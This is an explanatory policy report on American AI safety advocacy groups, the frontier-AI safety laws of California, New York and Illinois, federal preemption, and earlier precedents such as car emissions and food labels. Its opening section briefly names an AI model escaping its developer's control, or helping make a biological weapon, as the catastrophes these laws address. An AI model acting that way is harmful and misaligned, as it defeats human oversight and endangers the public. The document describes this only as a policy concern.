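# AI safety advocates and state legislatures: why they went there, what they won and what it cost

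## The groups, the laws they want and how state law reaches AI companies

Since 2023, American advocacy groups that worry about catastrophic risk from advanced AI have focused much of their legislative work on the states. They fear mass casualties or very large damage, which could happen if, for example, an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, shut down a water system or escaped its developer's control. Three states now have laws on the subject. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before the end of that year. Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which closely tracks the other two (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Congress has passed no equivalent, and some of its members, along with the Trump administration,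 have tried to keep states from regulating AI. Even people who share the groups' fears disagree about whether the state campaign was worth it.

### The groups

The groups' role in these laws depends on how California defines a bill's sponsor. In Congress and most states, the sponsor is the legislator who carries the bill, but California calls that legislator the author. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines a sponsor as the legislator, private individual or group "who develops a measure and advocates its passage." The sponsor usually brings an idea or a draft to a legislator, who then introduces it, according to *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (Micheli, 2024). An advocacy group can therefore openly supply the text, find the author and run the campaign. The floor analysis of SB 53 (California Legislature, 2025) lists three such groups as the bill's source: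 Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

Tax law also shapes what the groups can do. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts, but it may lobby only within limits. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and need not disclose its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argues that this secrecy does little harm in ordinary issue advocacy but becomes a problem once a 501(c)(4) gives money to super PACs, the campaign committees that can spend unlimited amounts on election advertising.

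The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) tied to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* lists two employees and revenue of $718,870 for 2023, the year the fund was founded. The fund co-sponsored SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its current priorities lean toward federal policy, and it lists them as American chip manufacturing, the security of computing hardware, the prevention of malicious use and international cooperation.

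Sneha Revanur founded Encode as Encode Justice in July 2020, at 15, before the current alarm about AI. She wanted to oppose Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that, according to The Hindu, would have replaced cash bail with an algorithm that scored defendants for risk. The group grew from a network of student volunteers into a professional advocacy organization with staff in San Francisco, Sacramento and Washington. It sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, campaigned for the New York and Illinois laws, and takes credit for building the coalition against federal attempts to block state AI laws. It also lobbies Congress on issues including deepfake pornography and nuclear launch authority. Encode says it takes no money from corporations or from executives at top AI companies. Its named funders include the Archewell and Heising-Simons foundations, as well as two major backers of work on catastrophic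 AI risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Unlike the other groups, Economic Security California Action treats AI as a side issue. It belongs to the Economic Security Project, a national network that Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes launched with a group of left-of-center activists, according to InfluenceWatch's *Economic Security Project Action*. The California group's agenda, *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State*, is mostly about guaranteed income, tax credits and monopoly power. The group was drawn to SB 53 partly by a provision on public access to computing power, which its *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) mentions before the safety rules.

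The Secure AI Project, the newest of SB 53's sponsors, was set up by Nick Beckstead, a philosopher by training who spent years making grants at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. In February 2025, Beckstead described the project as recently founded on his personal page, *About Me* (2025), and gave his previous job as policy lead at the Center for AI Safety. Scott Wisor, the project's policy director, later helped shape the Illinois bill. Staff often move between these organizations. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, was at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund during the SB 1047 campaign. Much of the state strategy has therefore come from one small professional circle.

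Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023 as a 501(c)(4) based in Washington. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* names the Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving among its donors and rules out money from for-profit corporations. Coefficient Giving was formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a grant of $3 million over two years. ARI did not open a state policy arm until September 2026. Carson's explanation, in Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026), was that the industry already treated the states as a main front and was investing accordingly.

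The Alliance for Secure AI, which is separate from the Secure AI Project, works more on public opinion than on legislation. It is a 501(c)(3) in Washington, and International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative* dates its launch to June 2025, with Brendan Steinhauser as chief executive. It began with a six-figure advertising campaign that used different messages for different political audiences, and it opposed the main federal attempts to stop state AI laws.

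Other advocates with the same fears worked only on Congress. The Center for AI Policy's whole mission was to persuade federal lawmakers directly. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, later wrote in a public appeal that traditional donors had declined to keep the group going and that it would have to close in about 30 days without new money. Funders' preferences, as well as the merits of working in Congress or the states, help explain where advocates ended up working.

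### What a frontier safety bill regulates

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models, and lawmakers identify such models mainly by the computing power used to train them. A frontier safety bill places duties on the company that trains one. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so these laws have little effect on a university laboratory or a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model.

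The Illinois law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or property damage above a high threshold. The developer must report an incident to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Every year an outside auditor checks whether the company is following its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. California and New York have similar publication and reporting requirements but no annual audit, and California also protects employees who report dangers. None of the three laws requires a developer to get a license before releasing a model.

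Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, count more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states. Nearly all of those bills deal with particular uses of AI. Illinois, for instance, already had laws on AI in hiring, deepfake pornography and the cloning of artists' voices. A hiring law applies to the employer who screens applicants, a deepfake law to the person who makes the image, and a chatbot law to the company that offers a companion chatbot to a child. Each deals with an injury to an identifiable person in the state, often one that has already happened. A frontier safety bill deals with a disaster that has not happened and could happen anywhere. These bills rely heavily on disclosure because the developer holds most of the information about how likely such a disaster is.

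The moratorium, the 2025 proposal to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, threatened both kinds of bill. It covered any state law that singled out AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, so it would have blocked a hiring rule as well as a catastrophic-risk rule. This shared threat gave the safety groups allies they could not have won on catastrophic risk alone. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Revanur described family-first conservatives, mothers whose children had died after using AI companions, and actors who feared voice cloning, all working against federal override. The shared threat also meant that the safety groups had to answer for the large number of state bills, most of which they had no part in writing.

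### Why one state's law can reach the whole country

A state can regulate a company that does business with its residents, wherever the company has its offices. For most products, companies can comply in one state without changing what they do elsewhere. A retailer, for example, can change what it sells in that state and leave its other stores alone. This is much harder for a frontier developer, because it trains one model at enormous expense and serves it to customers everywhere. It tests the model for safety before release, so the same testing covers users in every state. If it publishes a safety framework to satisfy California, people in other states can read it too.

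Some duties have less effect outside the state that imposes them. California lets developers keep their risk assessments of models in internal use out of public view. Under the amendments that the California State Assembly summarized, companies send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential. The information does not automatically reach regulators elsewhere or the public.

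California law also reaches AI companies because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in the state. Many of the employees who would notice a danger first work there and are covered by its whistleblower protections. A company would also find it much harder to withhold a model from the state where its engineers live than from a small state whose rules it disliked. During the SB 1047 campaign, Calvin said in a press release quoted by InfluenceWatch that California, as the home of many of the largest AI companies, ought to lead on rules for them.

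State laws have more effect when large states pass them. California, New York and Illinois hold about 20% of the country's people, but Illinois lawmakers estimated that they make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. Those lawmakers were promoting the bill, so their estimate is best treated as rough. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, reasons similarly. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, he described a plan to get large states to pass matching laws that would together work as a national standard, which he calls "reverse federalism."

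A single model and a single framework can satisfy every state only as long as the laws match. They would no longer do so if one state required something that another forbade, or if each state required its own audit on its own schedule. Companies call such a mix of laws a patchwork. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* supports the three laws but warns against states adding further provisions of their own.

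### How federal law can displace a state law

Congress can override these state laws through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Federal law displaces state law when the two conflict or when Congress intends to regulate a whole field alone. Congress can also explicitly displace state law in a statute, as the moratorium would have done, which lawyers call express preemption.

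How much power a state loses depends on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor lets states set stricter rules, as many do by requiring employers to pay more than the federal minimum wage. A ceiling prevents this, as the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 does by barring states from regulating an airline's rates, routes or services. The moratorium was an unusual ceiling because it included no federal AI rule to replace the state ones. Frazier and Thierer, who favor limits on state AI laws, respond that general laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still have applied, and that Congress also cleared away state rules for the early internet without creating a new regime to replace them.

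Congress can also limit state law on some subjects and leave others to the states. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing substantive obligations on developers in three areas, which Route Fifty describes as transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

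Courts can also strike down a state law without any action by Congress. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or impose a burden on interstate trade that far outweighs the local benefit. In 2005, for example, the Supreme Court struck down Michigan and New York rules that let in-state wineries ship wine to customers but kept out-of-state wineries from doing the same. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Frontier safety laws treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike, so a challenger would have to argue mainly that the laws burden interstate trade too much.

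### Two standards for judging a state law

Arguments about the state route often go wrong because the two sides judge state laws by different standards. One standard is whether the law itself makes a developer behave more safely, or helps officials and the public learn something they would otherwise have missed. The other is what the law leads the federal government to do, which could be to copy it, improve on it, ignore it or override it.

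A law's achievements are fairly judged against what companies were already doing. The office of Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, presented the bill as turning developers' voluntary commitments into law. Revanur acknowledged to Qureshi that many companies already published safety plans, and said the real gain lies in building regulatory capacity in states that could act quickly if the federal government does not. That is a real achievement if the capacity exists and someone eventually uses it. Until then, the direct effect of such a law is mostly to stop companies from quietly dropping their promises.

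The effect on Congress is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what it would have done if the states had not acted. The hopeful account is that states try out policies Congress can learn from. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares state bills with foreign and voluntary rules to draw lessons for a federal law. The pessimistic account is that state laws give industry a reason to seek a federal limit on state regulation, which could also override the hiring, deepfake and chatbot laws that other people fought for.

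A law can do well by one standard and badly by the other. A modest disclosure law might change little inside any company but still supply the text for a national statute. A strict law might change a good deal for a year or two, then provoke Congress into overriding it. Even being copied doesn't guarantee success, because if Congress turned a weak state law into a federal ceiling, no state could go further, including those that had been ready to.

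## Before 2023: how state laws led to national rules on earlier technologies

State legislatures moved ahead of Congress on car exhaust, food labels and personal data long before they turned to AI. In each case the affected companies had to decide whether they preferred a single federal law. Car makers and food manufacturers ended up under demanding national rules. Companies that use genetically modified ingredients got a mild national rule, and companies that trade in personal data got no general federal law. Advocates who hope state AI laws will lead to a good national law have reason to ask why these outcomes differed.

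### Why companies sometimes ask Congress to regulate them

Industries lobbied for some of the first major federal pollution laws, even though companies usually resist regulation. In *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued that inconsistent state rules can push an industry to seek a uniform federal rule. On their account, the car and soft coal industries saw state laws growing stricter and threatening to conflict, and wanted national standards that would displace them. They were partly challenging the flattering view that federal statutes come from a well-intentioned Congress.

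DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, named this idea defensive preemption and combined it with an older explanation of why supporters of regulation also go to Congress. Environmentalists and state officials want a federal floor for two reasons. A state that tightens its rules may lose factories to a state with looser ones, which economists call a race to the bottom. Pollution also crosses borders, so a state cannot clean up its air if its upwind neighbor does nothing. Industry wants a federal ceiling. State laws can lead both groups to seek federal legislation at once, which DeShazo and Freeman call the "regulatory sweet spot."

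Their main case was climate change, where neither of the usual reasons for a floor applies well. Greenhouse gases do little damage near the place that emits them, and no state can protect its climate by cutting its own emissions. They argued that state climate laws still increased the demand for a federal one, because the laws left environmentalists unsatisfied and gave industry new state rules to escape. Much the same could be true of catastrophic risk from AI.

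The theory is better at explaining when Congress acts than what it enacts. DeShazo and Freeman treat the form of a federal law as a separate question, which depends mostly on what the dominant interest groups want, the nature of the problem and which regulatory tools suit the businesses involved. State pressure can bring both sides into negotiations without determining which side does well in them.

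### The arithmetic of one rule against several

Suppose, for example, that a company sells space heaters in every state, and faulty heaters cause 1,000 house fires a year. Each state that regulates has a tenth of the company's customers, and its law prevents all 100 fires there. Because the states' rules differ, each law costs the company $10 million a year in separate designs, tests and paperwork. Congress could replace the state laws with a strict, moderate or weak federal ceiling.

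| Rules in force | Company's yearly cost | Fires prevented each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0 |
| One state law | $10 million | 100 |
| Three different state laws | $30 million | 300 |
| Three matching state laws | $12 million | 300 |
| Strict federal ceiling | $25 million | 1,000 |
| Moderate federal ceiling | $15 million | 600 |
| Weak federal ceiling | $5 million | 50 |

With no state laws, the company opposes any federal rule. With two, it pays $20 million a year and still prefers the state laws to a strict federal rule, which would cost it $25 million. A third state law would raise its cost to $30 million, so it would then prefer the federal rule. A credible threat of a third law is enough to send the company to Congress. If two states have acted and four others are considering bills, each with a one-in-four chance of passing, the company should expect one more law and an annual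 cost of $30 million.

Only a federal ceiling solves the company's problem, because under a strict federal floor it would pay $25 million plus the cost of whatever the more demanding states added.

Once the company is lobbying Congress, it has no reason to stop at a strict rule. A moderate federal ceiling would save it $15 million compared with the three state laws, and a weak one would save it $25 million. Fire safety advocates would gain from a strict or moderate federal rule but lose from a weak one, which would override state laws that prevent six times as many fires. A moderate rule would leave both sides better off than the three state laws do, but Congress is likely to pass one only if the advocates' allies have enough votes to block the weak version. Otherwise the company can hold out for the weak rule.

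Matching state laws spare an industry the cost of conflicting rules without any action by Congress. In the table, a company facing a single state law pays $10 million, so the only federal rule it wants is the weak one. If two more states copy that law word for word, the company can reuse most of its work and pays $1 million for each additional state. The three laws cost it $12 million in total, so it still has no reason to accept even a moderate federal rule.

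### Car emissions: strict national rules and an exception for California

In the early 1960s, worsening smog over Los Angeles led California to issue the first limits on car emissions in the United States. Manufacturers opposed the limits and, after losing, argued that California was a special case that neither Congress nor any other state needed to follow (Fu and Phillips-Robins, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). A few years later, New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own emissions rules, and the industry called for national standards.

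In 1965 Congress authorized the executive branch to write emissions rules for new vehicles, and in 1967, after a long fight, it barred states from setting their own. The federal appeals court in Washington later explained the ban in *Engine Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1996). Repeating the language of an earlier ruling, the court described a fear that fifty state regimes would form "an anarchic patchwork" that would be a nightmare for manufacturers.

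California kept its power to regulate because it was the first state to use it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), the state can apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver of the 1967 ban. No other state can write its own standards, but each may adopt California's in place of the federal ones. Manufacturers had found two sets of standards workable, but not more.

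The arrangement led to stricter federal rules. Carlson (2008), in *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change*, counts at least nine rounds of standards. Typically, California set ambitious limits and the federal government followed within a year or two. Between the mid-1960s and 1990, California's efforts led to standards that cut three major pollutants from new cars by more than 90%. Carlson adds that adopting California's rules nationwide at once might have cost far more than first letting one state find out what engineers could achieve.

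The Clean Air Act gives states more authority over factories and power plants than over new cars. According to a 2006 National Academies report on vehicle standards, control of new cars is largely federal, while the presumption for these fixed sources favors state authority. One statute can thus limit how strict state standards can be for a product sold nationally and leave local facilities to the states.

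The California exception also depended on later administrations and Congresses. In December 2007 the EPA refused a waiver for the state's greenhouse gas rules for cars, which at least 15 other states had planned to adopt. The Obama administration later granted it, the first Trump administration withdrew it and the Biden administration restored it. In May 2025 Congress overturned three waivers under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets simple majorities cancel recent federal rules. California sued. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the case depends largely on whether a waiver is a "rule". The Senate parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office had both advised that it was not.

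Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, reports that in June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers for possible cancellation. In August, *More Republicans go after California air pollution rule waivers* (Davidson, 2026) described House Republicans preparing resolutions against them. A carve-out in a federal AI law can likewise work for decades and still last only as long as it has political support.

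### Nutrition labels: one strict rule that states could enforce

Food manufacturers faced a similar threat in the late 1980s, when many states considered bills on nutrition labels. A company that sold the same cereal nationwide would have had to print different packages for different states or fit several states' requirements onto one box. The manufacturers lobbied Congress to preempt the state laws.

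State leaders feared that weak federal rules and distant enforcement would leave shoppers unprotected, and the George H. W. Bush administration at first doubted that preemption was necessary. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the administration accepted it once legislators had written tough rules and let states enforce but not change them. The resulting law, the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, led to the standard panel, now on nearly all packaged food, that lists calories, fat and other nutrients.

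Congress resolved much of the dispute by splitting enforcement from rule-making. Companies got one label, and state officials could take violators to court themselves, so they did not have to rely on a federal agency to notice every breach or have the staff to pursue it. Congress also let states require food safety warnings, which mattered to California because its voters had passed a law on toxic chemicals in 1986.

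A 1988 Surgeon General's report also helped by tying American diets to heart disease, some cancers and other illnesses. Food companies could dispute the details of a label, but they would have struggled to argue that shoppers had no use for the information.

### Genetically modified food: a weak rule in place of Vermont's

In 2014, Vermont enacted a law that required labels on food containing genetically modified ingredients. It took effect on July 1, 2016. Later that month, President Obama signed a federal law that barred states from requiring such labels and set a far weaker national standard instead. Companies could meet that standard with a symbol or with a code that shoppers scan with a phone, and they did not have to comply until 2022.

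Vermont was the only state with a labeling requirement in force, but Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect if enough other states joined them, and about half the states had bills or ballot initiatives pending. Several large manufacturers had also announced that they would print the Vermont label on packages nationwide, because keeping separate packaging for a state of about 600,000 people was impractical. Vermont's law was therefore on the way to setting the labeling rule for a country of more than 300 million.

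Opponents of Vermont's labeling law had a strong argument. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to a broad expert consensus that genetically modified food carried no additional risk, and many people believed that a prominent label would mislead shoppers by implying a danger. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that industry feared what the rule required, and its spread to other states, more than the inconvenience of one state having a different rule. That helps explain why manufacturers wanted a federal rule that was weak as well as uniform.

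Supporters of labeling won a national rule that most states had never required, but they lost the version they wanted and any chance of winning it in another state. This is the most worrying precedent for advocates of AI safety laws, because it shows that a state law can get the attention of Congress and still lead to a weaker national rule.

Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude from the episode that Congress should override a single outlying state only if the state's rule is unusual, is flawed in substance, and has a real prospect of becoming the national standard in practice. Congress doesn't have to follow these recommendations, and an industry with enough votes there could override a sound state law for the same commercial reasons.

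### Consumer privacy: matching state laws and no federal one

California's Consumer Privacy Act began as a ballot measure. Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer, financed a campaign to put privacy rules before the voters, and the legislature passed its own version in June 2018 in return for the measure's withdrawal. The law gives residents the right to see the data a company holds about them, to have the company delete it and to stop the company from selling it. Voters strengthened the law in 2020 and created a state agency to enforce it.

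Industry responded in part as the theory predicts. In September 2019, 51 chief executives asked Congress, in a Business Roundtable letter, for a national privacy law that would override state rules. But companies also sought milder laws in the statehouses. In 2021 Virginia passed a privacy law that they found much easier to accept. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so individuals cannot sue, and a company gets 30 days to correct a violation before it faces a penalty. Technology companies and their trade groups promoted similar bills elsewhere, and by the end of 2024 about 19 states had general privacy laws, most of them close to Virginia's, though Maryland's was notably stricter.

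The heater example shows how this could weaken the demand for a federal law. Once a company has built a system that complies with Virginia's law, complying with a near-copy in Tennessee or Indiana costs relatively little. California's law remains a separate and heavier burden, but companies can tolerate one large state with different rules, as car makers had found. The industry then wants a federal law only if it is weaker than California's and firmly preempts state laws, and advocates and Californians in Congress have strong reasons to oppose such a law. Lehane's plan for matching state AI laws relies on a similar process.

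Congress came close to passing a national privacy law in 2022. That July, a House committee voted 53 to 2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have replaced most state privacy laws and given individuals a limited right to sue. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, objected that the bill did not guarantee the protections her state already had, and the House never voted on it. A second bipartisan attempt failed in June 2024, when the same committee canceled a session to amend and vote on the bill. By the end of 2025, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive privacy law.

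*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) lists data privacy among the fields that cooperative federalism has governed, in which federal and state governments share the work. This is true of some data, such as medical records and information about young children, where states add to federal statutes. For most of the data that companies collect about adults, states have mostly cooperated with one another rather than with the federal government.

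### What separated the strong rules from the weak ones

These cases differed in how many states had acted, how firmly established their laws were, whether experts agreed about the hazard, and whether industry feared the state laws more than a federal one.

| | State activity | State laws in force | Expert view of the hazard | Industry's main fear | Federal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | California's limits, then bills in New York, Pennsylvania and elsewhere | California's | Smog was plainly harmful | Several engineering standards | Strict rules, with an exception for California |
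| Nutrition labels | Bills in many states | Few | Diet affects disease | Many different labels | Strict rules that states could enforce |
| Genetically modified food | Vermont's law, two conditional laws, and bills or initiatives in about half the states | Vermont's, for under a month | No additional risk | The label itself, and its spread | Weak ceiling |
| Consumer privacy | California's law, then about 18 others | Many | Real problem, with disagreement over the remedy | California's rules and private lawsuits | No general statute |

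The number of states that pass laws is not a reliable guide to whether Congress will act. One state's law, with others possible, was enough to bring Congress into the dispute over genetically modified food, while 19 state privacy laws have not produced a federal one. The early car and nutrition bills had force because they might have set different requirements in each state, which would have been expensive for companies selling one product nationally.

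Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that the best time to pass a federal law is after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they become entrenched. An entrenched law has officials who administer it, companies that have already paid to comply and politicians who will defend it. California got a permanent exception in the statute because it had regulated cars early, and its early privacy law gave its congressional delegation something to protect against a federal compromise. Advocates who win strong laws in a few large states may therefore both improve the terms of a federal bill and make it harder to pass.

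Expert agreement seems to affect how strong a national rule is more than whether there is one. Legislators who wanted strict rules on smog or nutrition had evidence that their opponents could not easily dismiss. Supporters of Vermont's labeling law could appeal to a shopper's right to know, but it was hard to argue that a compromise was dangerous when it still made the information available somewhere. Frontier safety bills are in a harder position than any of these because experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. That may be another reason to begin with disclosure, which legislators can defend even if they doubt the worst predictions.

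Industry's fear of state law is perhaps the strongest of the four conditions, and advocates can influence it. If they win different laws in different states, compliance becomes more expensive for companies, but the industry can then complain of a patchwork and has a better case for a federal ceiling on state rules. Matching laws are easier to defend but give companies less reason to accept a serious federal rule.

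Fear of state regulation may also lead an AI company to underestimate what Congress will do. If it asks for one federal rule, it could end up with a demanding federal agency. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn that a single national regulator can become a bottleneck, and cite criticism that the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission slow useful innovation. Congress has repeatedly given such agencies power over technical fields that states lack the staff to regulate.

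### Preemption without a replacement

The most consistent finding in the history by Fu and Phillips-Robins is that Congress seldom preempts state law without putting a federal rule in its place. Writing the federal rule also helps legislators decide which state powers to remove, so Congress rarely takes over a whole policy area. They also give a legal reason why preemption comes with a federal rule. As they read Supreme Court precedent, Congress cannot forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors there.

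The moratorium on state AI laws proposed in 2025 departed from this practice, and the Senate struck it out by 99 to 1. The airline law of 1978 was an earlier exception. It cut back federal as well as state control of fares and routes, although federal safety regulation stayed in place. Frazier and Thierer point to the early internet as another exception.

When Congress has preempted state law, it has usually felt obliged to offer something in return. This history therefore gives advocates some protection against outright removal of state law, but much less against a weak replacement such as the 2016 labeling law.

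### How far the precedents can be trusted

Three of the four cases ended in a federal statute, but historians of preemption study the cases in which Congress preempted state law. They tend to leave out subjects on which several states legislated and Congress did nothing, so these four cases cannot show how often state legislation leads to a federal law.

In 2007, DeShazo and Freeman saw state climate laws pushing industry and environmentalists toward Congress. They thought Congress would probably soon pass a national cap-and-trade law, under which companies buy and sell a limited number of emission permits. The House passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it, even though the conditions that seemed to lead to a federal law on cars were present: many states had acted, scientists largely agreed about the hazard and parts of industry wanted uniform rules.

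*A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston, 2014) offers another explanation for both the earlier successes and this failure. Johnston argues that states with dirty air were already regulating it by 1970, and that the Clean Air Act served heavily developed states by imposing costly standards on less developed rivals that might have attracted their factories. Industry and workers in the polluted states could therefore support it alongside local environmentalists. A carbon law had no such majority, because most states relied on coal or gas and would have been at a disadvantage to the few with plentiful hydroelectric or nuclear power.

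This account fits factories better than cars, since the federal rules on new cars stopped states from adding their own standards, as manufacturers had asked. But it includes a factor missing from the four conditions, which is how the costs of a federal law are spread across the states whose senators must vote for it. For frontier AI, those costs fall on a handful of companies, mostly in California. That should make a federal rule easier to pass than a carbon cap, unless senators elsewhere see those companies' growth as a national interest.

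The direction of influence is also uncertain. Carlson thinks that the 1985 theory explains some environmental laws but is clearly unsatisfying for state action on climate. In her account, the federal government first gave California and a group of northeastern states special responsibilities for air pollution, and they built up the staff and experience that later let them regulate greenhouse gases. The northeastern states also borrowed from a federal acid rain program to create a trading system for ozone pollution, which worked well enough that the EPA extended a version of it to 11 more states.

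State legislatures working on AI have had no comparable federal assignment, so the car precedent fits AI less closely than advocates might like. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of conditions that tend to occur together. Vermont's law was new, had few counterparts in other states, had weak scientific support and was likely to change packaging across the country. Any one of those facts might have been enough to make it fail.

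## 2023 to early 2024: federal efforts stall and advocates go to Sacramento

In 2023 Congress looked more likely than any state to regulate frontier AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and in the spring more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems. OpenAI's chief executive asked senators for rules, and members of both parties offered to write them. Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms* reports that the Congress that sat from January 2023 to January 2025 considered dozens of AI bills but enacted no law to regulate AI in the private market. Advocates often say they turned to the states because Congress failed to act. The timing only partly fits that explanation, because the first outline of California's bill appeared in September 2023, while the federal effort was still growing.

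### What Washington tried

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. He said that few companies could afford to build the most advanced systems and that those few needed "incredible scrutiny," and he proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. The following February, KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* quoted his call for scrutiny to show how little had come of it.

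The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, took up the licensing idea. On September 8 they published a one-page framework that would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to get a license from an independent oversight body and would allow people harmed by AI to sue. The framework went further than any of the three state laws now on the books.

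Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, chose to hear from experts first. Between September and December 2023 he held nine closed meetings, called Insight Forums, with more than 150 people from companies, universities, unions and civil rights groups. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that called for $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research and left Senate committees to write any safety rules.

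President Biden acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president power over industry for national defense. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report the training run, its security measures and its safety test results to the Commerce Department. In an August 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose podcast often covers AI risk, Nathan Calvin put the largest models then known at about 10^25 operations, so the order was aimed at the next generation. It gave officials no power to block a release, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

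Several bills got further than the licensing framework, but none reached a recorded vote of the full House or Senate.

| Proposal | What it would have done | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (June 2023) | Let people sue AI companies despite the law that shields websites from liability for users' posts | Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a recorded vote in December 2023, and another senator objected |
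| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (September 2023) | Licensed developers of advanced models | Its authors did not turn it into a bill in that Congress |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (November 2023) | Required companies to assess and report on the risks of some AI systems | A Senate committee approved it in July 2024 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (April 2024) | Gave the government's new AI Safety Institute a basis in statute | A Senate committee approved it in July 2024 |
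| Romney, Reed, Moran and King framework (April 2024) | Created federal oversight of models that could aid biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks | The senators introduced a bill in December 2024, and it expired within weeks |

Observers disagree about whether Congress was paralyzed. A bill had to pass a Republican House and, in practice, win 60 votes in a Democratic Senate. By August 2024, House Republicans had said they would support no new AI regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why California should lead on AI regulation*. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed California's bill, thinks the system worked. His *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* argues that Congress was alarmed by a new technology, listened to a wide range of experts and came away with more informed views. On that reading, Congress had made a decision and California was trying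 to reverse it.

### How Scott Wiener came to the issue

Wiener, a Democrat, represented San Francisco in the state senate, so many people who build AI were his constituents. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast episode recorded after SB 53 became law, he said that people he trusted, including employees of AI companies and start-up founders, had asked to talk to him about safety. At a series of dinners and salons, he said, they told him they were worried that the public was relying on companies' non-binding pledges. A 2024 New York Times report, reprinted in the NZ Herald, describes the same salons as gatherings of young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers.

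Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, reports that the author's former girlfriend briefed Wiener on AI risk after working out her pitch in the car on the way to his office. The rest of that account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill. Ball, who opposed the bill, traces Wiener's interest to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and took up AI risk early. He points out that Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, had given $500,000 to a pro-housing group by the time the group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. Wiener's housing allies and the AI safety groups did share a funder, but that is weak evidence that the funder influenced his views on AI.

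On September 13, 2023, Wiener published SB 294, an intent bill of less than three pages. Intent bills state what the legislature means to do and invite comment before the full text is written. Under the proposal, developers of frontier models would have had to test them for dangers and tell the state how they would respond to any they found, and would have been liable if they failed to take precautions. The bill did not say how much computing power would bring a model under the rules. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, Wiener's office named the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, among those it had consulted.

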